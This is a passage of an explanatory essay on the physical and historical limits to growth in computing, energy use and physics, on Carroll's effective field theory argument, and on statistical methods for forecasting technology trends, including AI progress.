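He also describes a less extreme computer made of ordinary matter, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and performs about 10^40 operations per second. It is about 50 billion times slower than the ultimate laptop, but steady doubling would reach it only about 70 years earlier. Later refinements of the physics also change the date relatively little. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* arrives at a limit a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for computers that perform many operations in parallel, which would end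 the doublings about 20 years earlier. For computers that perform operations one after another, its limit is a billion times lower, which would end them about 60 years earlier.

Lloyd's limit applies to one kilogram of matter, but people can build more computers. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, therefore considered everything that a civilisation could ever reach. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant galaxies eventually move out of reach, so a civilisation can gather only a finite amount of energy, which Krauss and Starkman estimate at 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Space in such a universe never cools to absolute zero, so processing a bit always takes some minimum amount of energy. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives a limit of about 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed over the whole of the future.

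"Universal Limits on Computation" concludes that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. Its limit on the number of bits corresponds to 399 doublings, which take just under 600 years at one every 18 months, so the 600-year figure appears to count from a civilisation's first bit. Humanity is well past that point, and Vinding reports that Krauss later gave our own civilisation less than 400 years. By these estimates, using all the matter and energy within reach would prolong the doublings by less than two centuries beyond the limit for a single kilogram.

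### An unusual period of history

Karnofsky draws a different lesson from the same arithmetic. If growth of 2% a year can last for at most another 82 centuries, then ours is probably among the eighty or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. The growth of the world economy looks normal and steady on a chart that begins in 1950, but on one that begins in 5000 BC it appears as a sudden, almost vertical rise at the end.

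Karnofsky sees three ways this period could end: growth could stagnate, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could become much faster until it reaches the limits. He doubts that stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has sped up over thousands of years. He cites the researcher David Roodman, whose hyperbolic curve, fitted to the history of the world economy, reaches infinity this century. The economy cannot follow that curve to its end, and Karnofsky takes this to mean that it might grow as fast as it physically can before it runs into a limit.

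Vinding, by contrast, thinks the fastest growth in history may already be over, though he is not confident. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 but by only about 3% a year when he wrote, although it had doubled three times in between. Earlier in history, three doublings had brought faster growth. He also points out that growth since 1980 has been near the bottom of the range Roodman's model predicts. The limits on atoms and energy cannot settle the disagreement, because they are compatible with both a gradual slowdown and a sudden acceleration.

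### Motors, lamps and heat pumps

Murphy and Vinding also make a shorter-term argument about the efficiency of existing machines. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion. Lighting has improved from about 0.3 lumens (a measure of visible light) per watt for a candle to 8–15 for an incandescent bulb and 75–120 for an LED. Murphy calculates that LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. If lighting continued to become ten times more efficient each century, it would reach that limit in about 50 years.

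Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, adds that the best solar panels convert more than 40% of the sunlight they receive, so no amount of human or machine intelligence could make them ten times more efficient. He gives this as one of several reasons to doubt that economic growth will suddenly speed up. He also argues that growth depends on improving a vast collection of tools together, so hardware and energy would soon limit what machines could achieve by designing better software.

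Other common technologies are much further from their limits. Heat pumps, which warm a building by drawing heat from the air outside, are a good example. Carnot's theorem gives the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work when it runs between a hot temperature T_H and a cold temperature T_C, both measured in kelvin:

η = 1 − T_C/T_H

A heat pump is such an engine running in reverse, so the most heat it can deliver per unit of electricity is the inverse of the engine's maximum efficiency, T_H/(T_H − T_C). If the room is at 20 °C (293 K) and the air outside is at 10 °C (283 K), the limit is 293/10, or about 29. Present heat pumps deliver about four units of heat, a seventh of the maximum. When it is −10 °C outside, the limit falls to about 10. Radiators must also be warmer than the room, which lowers the limit further. Heat pumps can therefore still improve, but by less on the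 cold days when people need heating most.

Mining machines that crush rock use only about 1% of their energy to break it. A typical field of crops turns about 0.1% of the sunlight it receives into food, and raising animals is about ten times less efficient. Photosynthesis loses too much energy for crops ever to come close to 100%, but a large improvement is possible in principle.

The efficiency argument therefore applies to some technologies much more than to others. It also concerns only how much energy a machine wastes, and a machine can become more useful without wasting less. Electric motors have been efficient for decades, yet engineers keep finding new uses for them, such as drones. Some of Vinding's other evidence has not held up. In the same essay, he wrote that the rapid growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI systems did not appear to have continued after 2018,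 but developers have since trained far larger ones.

### What the ceilings mean for 2035, and for faster growth

Physical limits several centuries away hardly affect a forecast for 2035. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would be less than a quarter higher by then. Even if it doubled every year from now on, it would not exceed the sunlight reaching the Earth until about 2040. Computing power that doubled every two years would double only four or five more times by 2035, while the computers of 2000 were 133 doublings below Lloyd's limit.

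Faster growth brings the ceilings closer. Nachtrieb and Smith express this in a simple formula for the time until growth reaches a ceiling:

t = k/r

where r is the growth rate. For a limit on the rate of energy use, k is the natural logarithm of the ceiling divided by present use. The present rate is 633 exajoules (billion billion joules) a year, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 8,600 times that rate, which makes k about 9.1. With their figures, the formula gives these times in years:

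| Ceiling | 1% a year | 3% a year | 15% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 910 | 300 | 60 | 13 |
| All deuterium in the oceans | 1,930 | 680 | 150 | 34 |
| The Sun's entire output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 200 | 44 |

Nachtrieb and Smith include 15% because they think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. AI's electricity use has grown by about 15% a year over the past five years, but by their figures it was only 1.5% of the world's total in 2024. From that small base, AI would need about a century of 15% growth to use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. The table's figure of 60 years applies only if all the world's energy use starts growing by 15% a year immediately.

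The same holds for the economy. Karnofsky calculates that a world economy doubling every year would reach the limit of the galaxy's atoms within about 250 years, and one doubling every month would reach it within 20 years. Hanson has suggested that the economy might switch to doubling every week or two sometime in the next seventy years or so. At one doubling every 15 days, the growth that takes 10,000 years in Hanson's atom calculation would take only 27 years. Vinding infers that if Hanson is right about the switch, growth will nearly stop within a century or two. Explosive growth would therefore have to be short, but it could still be very large, since energy use on Earth could increase more than 8,000-fold before it matched the incoming sunlight.

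## The case that physics useful to technology is already known

Lloyd and Murphy calculated their limits from the known laws of physics. A newly discovered law could change those limits or give engineers a new force or particle to use. Several physicists and writers doubt that there will be another such discovery. Some argue from history that the discoveries most useful to technology came early. The physicist Sean Carroll argues on technical grounds that any undiscovered particle or force has no noticeable effect on ordinary matter.

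### Feynman, Horgan and Ricón

In *Seeking New Laws*, a 1964 lecture published in 1965, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the search for fundamental laws has to end one day. Physicists might find all the laws, or they might explain 99.9% of phenomena but find experiments on the rest so difficult and expensive that each remaining discrepancy takes longer to measure and is less interesting than the last. He compared his own age to the discovery of America, which could happen only once. But he added, "I don't mean we're finished", and he was right. Over the next decade or so, physicists completed the Standard Model, which describes all the known particles and every known force except gravity.

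In his 1996 book *The End of Science*, the science journalist John Horgan predicted "no more great revelations" comparable to those of Darwin, Einstein, or Watson and Crick. He repeated the prediction in Scientific American's *The End-of-Science Bandwagon Is Getting Crowded*, explaining that he meant "pure" science, which seeks knowledge for its own sake. He expected people to keep finding uses for what scientists already knew.

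Horgan later found some support in a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, which he describes in Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science*. They asked scientists to compare the importance of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. In physics, discoveries from the 1920s and 1930s ranked highest, and those from later decades ranked lower, apart from a recovery in the 1960s. Rankings in chemistry and medicine stayed roughly level. The survey measures importance to scientists, which may differ from usefulness to engineers.

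Ricón's claim is narrower than Horgan's, since it covers only fundamental discoveries that would help engineers. Antigravity would count, as would a computer that beat quantum computers by using some extension of quantum mechanics. The Higgs boson, a particle detected in 2012, does not count because nobody has found a use for it. Ricón expects physicists to discover more particles and probably a theory that unites all the forces. He also expects research on complex systems such as the human body to improve medicine.

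Ricón's main argument is a thought experiment in which he removes discoveries from the modern world, starting with the most recent. Daily life would be the same without the discovery of the Higgs boson or quarks (the constituents of protons and neutrons). Without general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, satellite navigation would fail. Without quantum mechanics there would be no lasers or modern electronics, though he thinks the world would still be fairly recognisable, which it would not be without classical physics. He concludes that each fundamental discovery has been less useful than the one before.

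The comparison favours old discoveries, because engineers have had longer to use them and later technologies build on them. The first GPS satellite went into orbit in 1978, 63 years after Einstein completed general relativity. The Standard Model is only about fifty years old. Ricón may also underrate quantum mechanics, without which Kurzweil's curve for computing would have ended with vacuum tubes.

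If Ricón is right, and he is about 90% sure he is, a society that values science only for its practical results should move money and talented people out of theoretical physics. He says this with some regret because he values the knowledge for its own sake.

### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that progress in knowledge has no end. Interviewed by Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he said he did not believe in a final theory of physics, because "deeper theories will always reveal still deeper problems". In his view, only the laws of physics can stop people from creating knowledge. Horgan admired the book but thought its central hope was wishful thinking, and called it delusional in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*

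Deutsch and Ricón could both be right, because people could keep learning about distant galaxies or the first second of the universe without that knowledge helping them build anything new. Ricón notes that the discoveries Deutsch cites against Horgan come from cosmology and have no practical use. Another common objection is that nobody can predict future theories, since anyone who could would already have them. Ricón replies that people can still rule some theories out. He is confident, for example, that no future theory will allow a heat engine to exceed Carnot's limit.

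Physicists can also find new uses for a law long after they have written it down. In the 1980s, Deutsch and others worked out how a computer could exploit quantum mechanics, a theory that was then about sixty years old. Their work does not contradict Ricón's claim, because they discovered no new particle or force.

### Fifty years of stagnation

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that the foundations of physics have made no progress since physicists completed the Standard Model in the mid-1970s. In *The crisis in physics is not only about physics* (2019), she points out that theorists predicted even the Higgs boson in the 1960s. The big problems, such as the nature of dark matter and how to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, are more than eighty years old. She does not count the 1998 discoveries that neutrinos have mass and that the expansion of the universe is accelerating,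 but neither has led to new technology.

In *The Present Phase of Stagnation in the Foundations of Physics*, published in Nautilus, Hossenfelder answers the claim that slow periods are normal by pointing out that the number of physicists grew about a hundredfold between 1900 and 2000. At that rate of growth, physicists today do as much work in 14 months as physicists a century ago did in 40 years. She does not take the figure literally, because discoveries do not speed up in proportion to the number of physicists, but it makes fifty years without a breakthrough seem much longer.

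Hossenfelder mostly blames the theorists. She says they have made tens of thousands of wrong predictions by pursuing ideas that were elegant or popular with colleagues, when they should have worked on contradictions within existing theories. Experiments have also become so expensive that physicists can afford only a few, which makes lucky discoveries rarer. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit puts more weight on the success of the Standard Model. In *Why the foundations of physics have not progressed for 40 years*, he says it works too well, up to the highest energies experiments have reached.

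If Woit is right about why physics has stagnated, there may be little left to find within reach of experiments. But useful laws could remain undiscovered if theorists have been looking in the wrong places. In Cosmos' *Who's killing physics?*, Hossenfelder rejects the view that all remaining discoveries will be irrelevant to everyday life. She thinks a revision of quantum mechanics, for example, would almost certainly affect technology.

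The experimental record has changed little since she wrote. On 3 November 2026, physicists from the LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced evidence for a rare decay of a short-lived particle called a B meson. It happens about once in ten billion decays, and physicists had been looking for it for 42 years (Farkas, 2026, *After 42 Years of Searching, Physicists Find Evidence*). Undiscovered particles could have changed the rate, but *LHCb finds evidence for a one-in-10-billion B-meson decay* (Feldman, 2026) reports that the measurement further constrains physics beyond the Standard Model.

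### Michelson's sixth decimal place

Physicists have thought their work was nearly complete before. The best-known example is the American physicist Albert Michelson, who wrote in a 1903 book that the important fundamental laws "have all been discovered". Many writers misdate this quotation to 1894, when he gave a more cautious speech, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*. He said in the speech that it is never safe to claim that the future holds no marvels more astonishing than those of the past, and he thought it only "probable" that physicists had established most of the basic principles. He expected further progress to come mainly from applying them precisely, and quoted an unnamed physicist who expected to find future truths "in the sixth place of decimals".

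Even the cautious version soon looked wrong. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within about thirty years. The bolder statement of 1903 is harder to excuse because Michelson knew about the first three discoveries by then.

Michelson was partly right about the decimals. His book gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers found because Uranus strayed slightly from its predicted path. Relativity later explained a similarly tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Ricón thinks a charitable reading of Michelson still holds, because quantum mechanics and relativity are small corrections in most situations. That reading is too charitable for a question about technology, because so much technology uses quantum mechanics.

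The computer scientist Lance Fortnow draws a general objection from this history in *Physics of Everyday Life* (2019). He argues that leading thinkers in ancient Greece, or in the century after Newton, would probably also have said that they understood the physics of everyday life. Carroll himself began his first long statement of the claim, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), by admitting that physicists are infamous for announcing that they have nearly figured everything out.

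The physics of 1894 could not explain some ordinary things, such as what kept the Sun hot or why a glowing poker is red and not blue. Physicists today have no similar list of everyday phenomena that contradict their basic laws. Carroll's main reply, however, is that physicists can know where modern theories will work, unlike older ones.

### Effective field theory

In quantum field theory, particles are ripples in fields that fill all of space. An electron is a ripple in the electron field, and a photon, or particle of light, is a ripple in the electromagnetic field. Physicists specify a theory by listing its fields and the ways they affect one another.

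An effective theory covers only a limited range of phenomena. People use such theories all the time. As *Counting operators in Effective Field Theories* (2022) points out, nobody needs a theory of everything to use a lever or predict how the planets move. In particle physics, effective theories leave out the details at very short distances.

Studying shorter distances requires higher energies. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam (2024) explains that no probe can reveal anything smaller than its wavelength, and a shorter wavelength requires more energy. Particle physicists measure energy in electronvolts (eV), and one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a voltage of one volt. Collisions at 10^11 eV reveal details about 2 × 10^−18 metres across, hundreds of times smaller than a proton.

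In the early 1970s the physicist Kenneth Wilson showed systematically how to calculate what happens at low energies without knowing what happens at higher ones. Physicists choose a cutoff energy, Λ, and describe only processes below it. Whatever happens above the cutoff can affect those processes only by changing the strengths of the interactions between the known fields. Physicists can measure the strengths that matter, so they do not need to know what produces them. If they choose a different cutoff, the strengths change to compensate and the predictions stay the same.

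Carroll illustrates this with the potential energy V of the simplest kind of field, φ:

V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the mass of the field's particles, and the coefficients c₃, c₄ and so on are plain numbers. The series has infinitely many terms, but the later ones contribute little at energies far below Λ because their coefficients are divided by Λ, Λ² and higher powers. In a process with energy E, the φ⁵ term is suppressed by a factor of about E/Λ, and the φ⁶ term by about (E/Λ)². For a chemical reaction at 10 eV and a cutoff of 10^11 eV, these factors are 10^−10 and 10^−20.

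This reasoning assumes that the coefficients are not enormous. Physicists call such an assumption "naturalness", and it usually holds in theories where they can calculate the coefficients. Hossenfelder scorns naturalness as a guide to finding new particles. But Carroll relies on a much weaker version of it, because c₆ would have to be around 10^20 before the φ⁶ term mattered in chemistry. He also cites experiments that limit such terms directly.

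Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of beta decay is a good example of an effective theory. It described a neutron turning into a proton and emitting an electron as if all the particles met at a single point. *Emergence* (2025) cites it as a theory that worked at low energies before anyone knew the deeper one. The strength of Fermi's interaction corresponds to an energy of about 3 × 10^11 eV, near which the theory has to fail. In 1983 physicists at CERN found the particle the theory had left out, the W boson, with a mass equivalent to 8 × 10^10 eV. Fermi's theory had therefore provided a rough estimate of where it would break down, although new physics appeared at a somewhat lower energy.

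Newton's theory of gravity gave no indication of where it would fail. It turned out to fail where gravity is strong, but for all anyone knew before Einstein, it could just as well have failed where gravity is very weak, at high speeds, or for objects made of antimatter. Physicists could trust it only in the kinds of situation where they had tested it. By contrast, an effective field theory that passes its tests up to a certain energy should also hold at lower energies in untested situations, provided its basic assumptions are correct.

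### The argument in six steps

The full argument comes from Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. (To say that the everyday world supervenes on a theory means that nothing in it could be different unless something described by the theory were different too.) Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. There are good reasons to believe that the laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
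2. The Core Theory, which consists of the Standard Model and general relativity for weak gravity, is such a theory, and it agrees with all experiments in the everyday range.
3. Within this framework, the Core Theory could be wrong in only two ways: the known fields might behave differently from what physicists think, or there might be additional fields.
4. A difference in behaviour large enough to matter would grossly violate the expectations of effective field theory, and experiments also limit it.
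5. Experiments show that the particles of any additional field are too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to matter in everyday life.
6. So there are good reasons to believe that physicists know all the laws underlying everyday life.

For the first step, Carroll relies on a result by the physicist Steven Weinberg. If quantum mechanics and special relativity are correct, distant events do not affect each other, and nature contains particles at low energies, then any deeper theory should look like a quantum field theory at those energies. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

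Carroll sets a generous upper limit of 10^9 eV per particle for everyday life. The relevant measure is energy per particle, because even a heavy, fast-moving object has little energy in each of its atoms.

| Process | Energy (eV) |
|---|---|
| Motion of one proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Binding of the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10^7 |
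| Carroll's boundary of everyday life | 10^9 |
| Energy up to which experiments have tested the Core Theory thoroughly | 10^11 |

Physicists have thoroughly explored energies up to 100 times higher than the boundary and about ten billion times higher than those of chemistry.

### Why an undiscovered particle would have shown up

Step 5 has to rule out the possibility that an unnoticed particle is all around us. Neutrinos show that particles can be common and nearly undetectable. About ten trillion of them pass through every square centimetre each second, yet only about one in a lifetime interacts with the atoms in a person's body. A new particle would have to interact much more strongly than that to affect everyday objects.

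Carroll uses crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory, to show that physicists would already have produced such a particle. Suppose an unknown particle X affects electrons by exchanging another particle, Y, with them. Physicists draw this as a diagram in which an electron and an X come in, exchange a Y, and go out again. Turned by ninety degrees, the diagram describes a different process, in which an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, annihilate into a Y, which turns into an X and an anti-X. Crossing symmetry means that the same mathematics gives the strength of both processes. If X affects electrons noticeably, then collisions between electrons and positrons with enough energy must produce it.

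CERN carried out such collisions at the Large Electron–Positron Collider. X would have shortened the life of a particle called the Z boson by giving it another way to decay, even though the detectors could not have seen X directly. A shorter life means a wider spread in the Z's measured energy. From this spread, physicists calculated that the Z decays into 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, compared with three in the Standard Model. One more kind of particle that interacts as strongly as neutrinos do would have brought the result close to four. This rules out any such particle with a mass below about 4 × 10^10 eV, half that of the Z.

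This test could miss heavier particles, but they cannot be common, because their gravity would then exceed what astronomers have measured for dark matter. Particles with a mass of 3 × 10^11 eV could number no more than about one per litre, while a litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules.

The remaining possibility is a field whose individual particles interact too weakly to detect, but which adds up to a noticeable force between large objects, as gravity does. Physicists have searched for such a "fifth force" by measuring the attraction between objects made of different materials. Carroll summarises how strong it could still be:

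| Range of the force | Greatest strength that experiments allow |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre or more | A thousandth of gravity |
| 0.1 millimetres | About the same as gravity |
| 1 micrometre | A billion times gravity, but only 10^−27 of electromagnetism |
| 0.1 nanometres (the size of an atom) | A millionth of electromagnetism |

At short range the limits are much looser, but there the electrical forces between atoms would swamp any new force.

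### Assumptions that could fail

Carroll lists several ways his conclusion could be false. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that the atoms in a brain produce it but the same atoms in a cantaloupe do not. Effective field theory does not allow this, and Carroll knows of no careful experimental search for it. The outcomes of quantum measurements might follow some hidden pattern, although all the evidence suggests that they are random. Finally, the world might not be purely physical.

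The argument assumes that quantum mechanics is correct, so it also cannot rule out the revision of the theory that Hossenfelder hopes for. Its only support on this point is how accurately experiments have confirmed quantum mechanics so far.

Adlam questions a different assumption, that events on small scales completely determine those on large ones. The mathematics that connects different scales in quantum field theory can often be used in both directions, which leaves open whether small or large scales are more fundamental. Adlam presents this as a possibility worth exploring, but the idea gives no particular reason to expect new effects in everyday objects.

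All these possibilities would require a radical change in physics, and no experiment currently points to one. They are good reasons not to be certain of Carroll's conclusion, but they do not make it improbable.

### Technology beyond everyday conditions

A reader of Carroll's *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* (2015) objected that what counts as "everyday life" could change, since future devices might use exotic phenomena. Technology already goes beyond everyday conditions. Some machines that make X-rays for research on drugs and materials accelerate electrons to several billion electronvolts, which is above Carroll's boundary but well within the range where the Core Theory has passed its tests. Engineers would have to go beyond about 10^11 eV to have much chance of finding new physics.

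The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator, needs a ring 27 kilometres long to give two colliding protons a combined energy of about 10^13 eV. This is less than two millionths of a joule, but it is extraordinarily concentrated. Carroll expects any new particles to be of little use, because they will either require multi-billion-dollar accelerators to produce and decay within zeptoseconds (10^−21 seconds), or interact too weakly for anyone to manipulate. He thinks the last new particle that engineers put to use was arguably the pion, discovered in 1947.

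This part of the argument has a gap. Carroll's physics allows undiscovered particles that are short-lived, weakly interacting or extremely rare, but his discussion of technology covers only the first two kinds. A heavy, stable particle that interacts strongly with matter could be almost absent from nature and still be useful if engineers could manufacture and store it. The six steps don't exclude this. But nobody has found such a particle, and accelerators would probably produce it in minute quantities at enormous cost.

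### Unknown effects in materials

Carroll's argument leaves much more room for discoveries about how known particles behave in large numbers. In 1986, for example, physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures well above those ordinary superconductors need. Physicists still have no generally accepted theory of how these materials work. In Discover's *The Effective Field Theory of Everyday Life Revisited*, Carroll replies that not understanding superconductivity, cancer or consciousness does not cast doubt on the laws that govern the particles involved.

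Many materials specialists agree with him about the laws but draw a different lesson. *Reductionism, emergence, and Sean Carroll* (2010), a post on a nanoscale physics blog, recalls that the physicist Robert Laughlin said much the same thing at Stanford in the 1990s. Laughlin wanted to show the limits of an approach to physics that looks only for the basic laws.

Physicists disagree about whether this limit is one of principle. George Ellis argues in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) that some properties of materials cannot be derived from the laws of their particles, even in principle. He challenged his opponents to derive a theory of high-temperature superconductivity from those laws. In *Misconceptions on Effective Field Theories and spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2020), Luu and Meißner admit that they have not done so, but reply that this does not prove it impossible.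 They give the example of a state of the carbon nucleus, essential for life, that physicists could not calculate in this way until 2011.

Engineers can benefit from new effects whichever side is right, because they can use a material before anyone has explained it. In a passage quoted in *Contemplating the End of Physics*, the physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf suggests that physicists could also invent a law first and then design a material that obeys it. Such a material would contain only familiar particles, so it would not count as new fundamental physics in Ricón's sense.

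Carroll and Ricón therefore have a strong case that engineers will have to work with the fundamental laws already known. But we can infer little from this about how fast technology will advance under those laws. The first transistor was built in 1947, the year the pion was discovered, and relied on quantum mechanics from the 1920s. If Carroll is right about the pion, computing has grown from that transistor to today's AI without using any particles or forces discovered since.

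## The case for trusting measured trends over short periods

Some forecasters treat a measured trend as the best default forecast for a limited period, and trust it less the further ahead it reaches. They do not expect progress to accelerate forever, or physics to stop it soon. They can use the trend without knowing what drives it or where it will level off, but they need to know how long to trust it and how large the errors will be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated those errors from the past costs of dozens of technologies.

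### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond generalise Moore's law: the cost of a technology tends to fall by the same percentage each year, but with random ups and downs. If y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, their basic model is

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

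The more common method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past prices and treat each departure from it as temporary. In a random walk, by contrast, shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the forecaster starts from the new price and does not expect it to return to the old line. Farmer and Lafond found that using a random walk made forecasts more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

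To forecast the cost τ years ahead, they multiply the average change over the past m years by τ and add the result to the latest value of y. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and also because the past average is only an estimate of the true drift. If E is the forecast error and K the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the expected value of (E/K)² is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

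The τ in the last bracket comes from new shocks and τ²/m from the misjudged drift. The two are equal when τ = m, which is when the forecast reaches as far into the future as the data reach into the past. Further ahead, the misjudged drift causes most of the error. The formula gives these typical errors, in multiples of K:

| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
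|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

If yearly shocks are around 10%, an error of 6.0 means the forecast is off by a factor of about 1.8, and an error of 14.1 means it is off by a factor of about 4.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each possible date in the past, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

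The errors grew with how far ahead the forecast was, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tend to come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress often follows another. Once Farmer and Lafond added this to the model, it matched the errors well. Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest they tested in detail. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, some evidence suggested that costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, but few records were long enough to test this.

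Technologies that improved quickly were also less predictable. The typical yearly shock was 0.24 for transistors, whose costs fell by about 40% a year, but only 0.02 for American milk, which became about 2% cheaper each year. If the same relationship holds for AI, forecasters should expect large errors when they extrapolate its fast-moving trends.

Later work by the same group compared this method with Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) explains that production often grows exponentially for decades, which makes the two methods hard to tell apart. Their forecasts diverge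 when production growth slows, because Wright's law then predicts a slower fall in costs.

The group has since moved from studying costs to studying adoption. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) examined 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had remarkably similar shapes. Using that shared shape, they could typically forecast a technology's growth to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and when it had reached only 5% of its final level. One technology's short record alone could not support such a forecast. Individual forecasts remain uncertain, and the 90% range for solar power in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours (trillions of kilowatt-hours) a year.

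### The price of solar panels in 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar panels, which cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. After inflation, the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. From 33 yearly changes they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a typical shock of 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is therefore

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt

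in 2013 dollars. When the calculation allows for runs of shocks, the standard error of the logarithm is about 1.03. The 95% range extends two standard errors each way, which means dividing and multiplying the central forecast by about 7.9. It runs from 2 cents to $1.18.

The top of this range is about 60 times the bottom, even with more than three decades of data. The forecast is still informative, because it gives only about a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013. Costs have kept falling since. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports International Renewable Energy Agency figures showing that the cost of large solar plants fell for the fifteenth year in 2025. The 88% fall averages 13% a year over 15 years, although it covers whole plants and not just panels.

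### Trends chosen because they were smooth

The 53 technologies are a favourable sample. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost records were available and dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined cane sugar. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster halfway through it would not have had. The errors grew in the same way when they removed half of the 53 at random, but that check did not include the technologies they had already dropped.

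Most technologies do not improve like transistors. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. The study of 120 mature technologies is biased toward successes because it excludes inventions that never caught on.

The tests therefore show that steady improvement tends to persist in technologies known to have improved steadily, but they do not show how likely a newly noticed trend is to prove steady. A forecaster who looks through many charts and picks the straightest will sometimes pick one that is straight by chance.

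### Expecting a trend to last as long again

In a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander offered a simpler rule, which he calls Lindy's law: people who know nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long as it already has. He gives the example of a visitor to a geyser. If the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, the visitor is extremely unlikely to see it erupt within the hour, but if it last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is quite likely.

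The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a trend has lasted T years, and the present is equally likely to be any point in its total life. The trend will end within another t years only if more than T/(T + t) of its life has already passed. The probability of that is

1 − T/(T + t)

Alexander dates the current period of rapid AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. On that basis, it has a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least another seven.

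He also says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which is true of the median but not of the mean. The formula assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting longer than a given time falls as a power of that time. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) gives the mean remaining life as T/(c − 1), where T is the time lasted so far and c is the exponent. Alexander's 22% chance that the trend ends within two years corresponds to c = 1, for which the mean is infinite. A mean of seven more years requires c = 2, which raises that chance to 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. Alexander also wonders what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

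In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) gives the rule a better foundation. Suppose a trend has a fixed but unknown chance of ending each year. Each year it survives is evidence that the chance is low, so its expected remaining life rises. If all rates of ending seem equally likely at the outset, the result is exactly Alexander's formula. Ord finds the rule a good starting estimate when little besides age is known, but other information can quickly improve on it. For example, applying the rule to a 90-year-old would give a lifespan of 180 years, which we can reject because we know how long humans live.

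The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start, and dates GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of its kind, to that year, although the company released it in 2018. Other people might start with the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012, or with the first models trained to reason at length, in 2024. As of 2026, the formula gives:

| Start of the trend | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of lasting 10 more years |
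|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 13% | 58% |
| 2017 | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 22% | 41% |
| 2024 | 50% | 17% |

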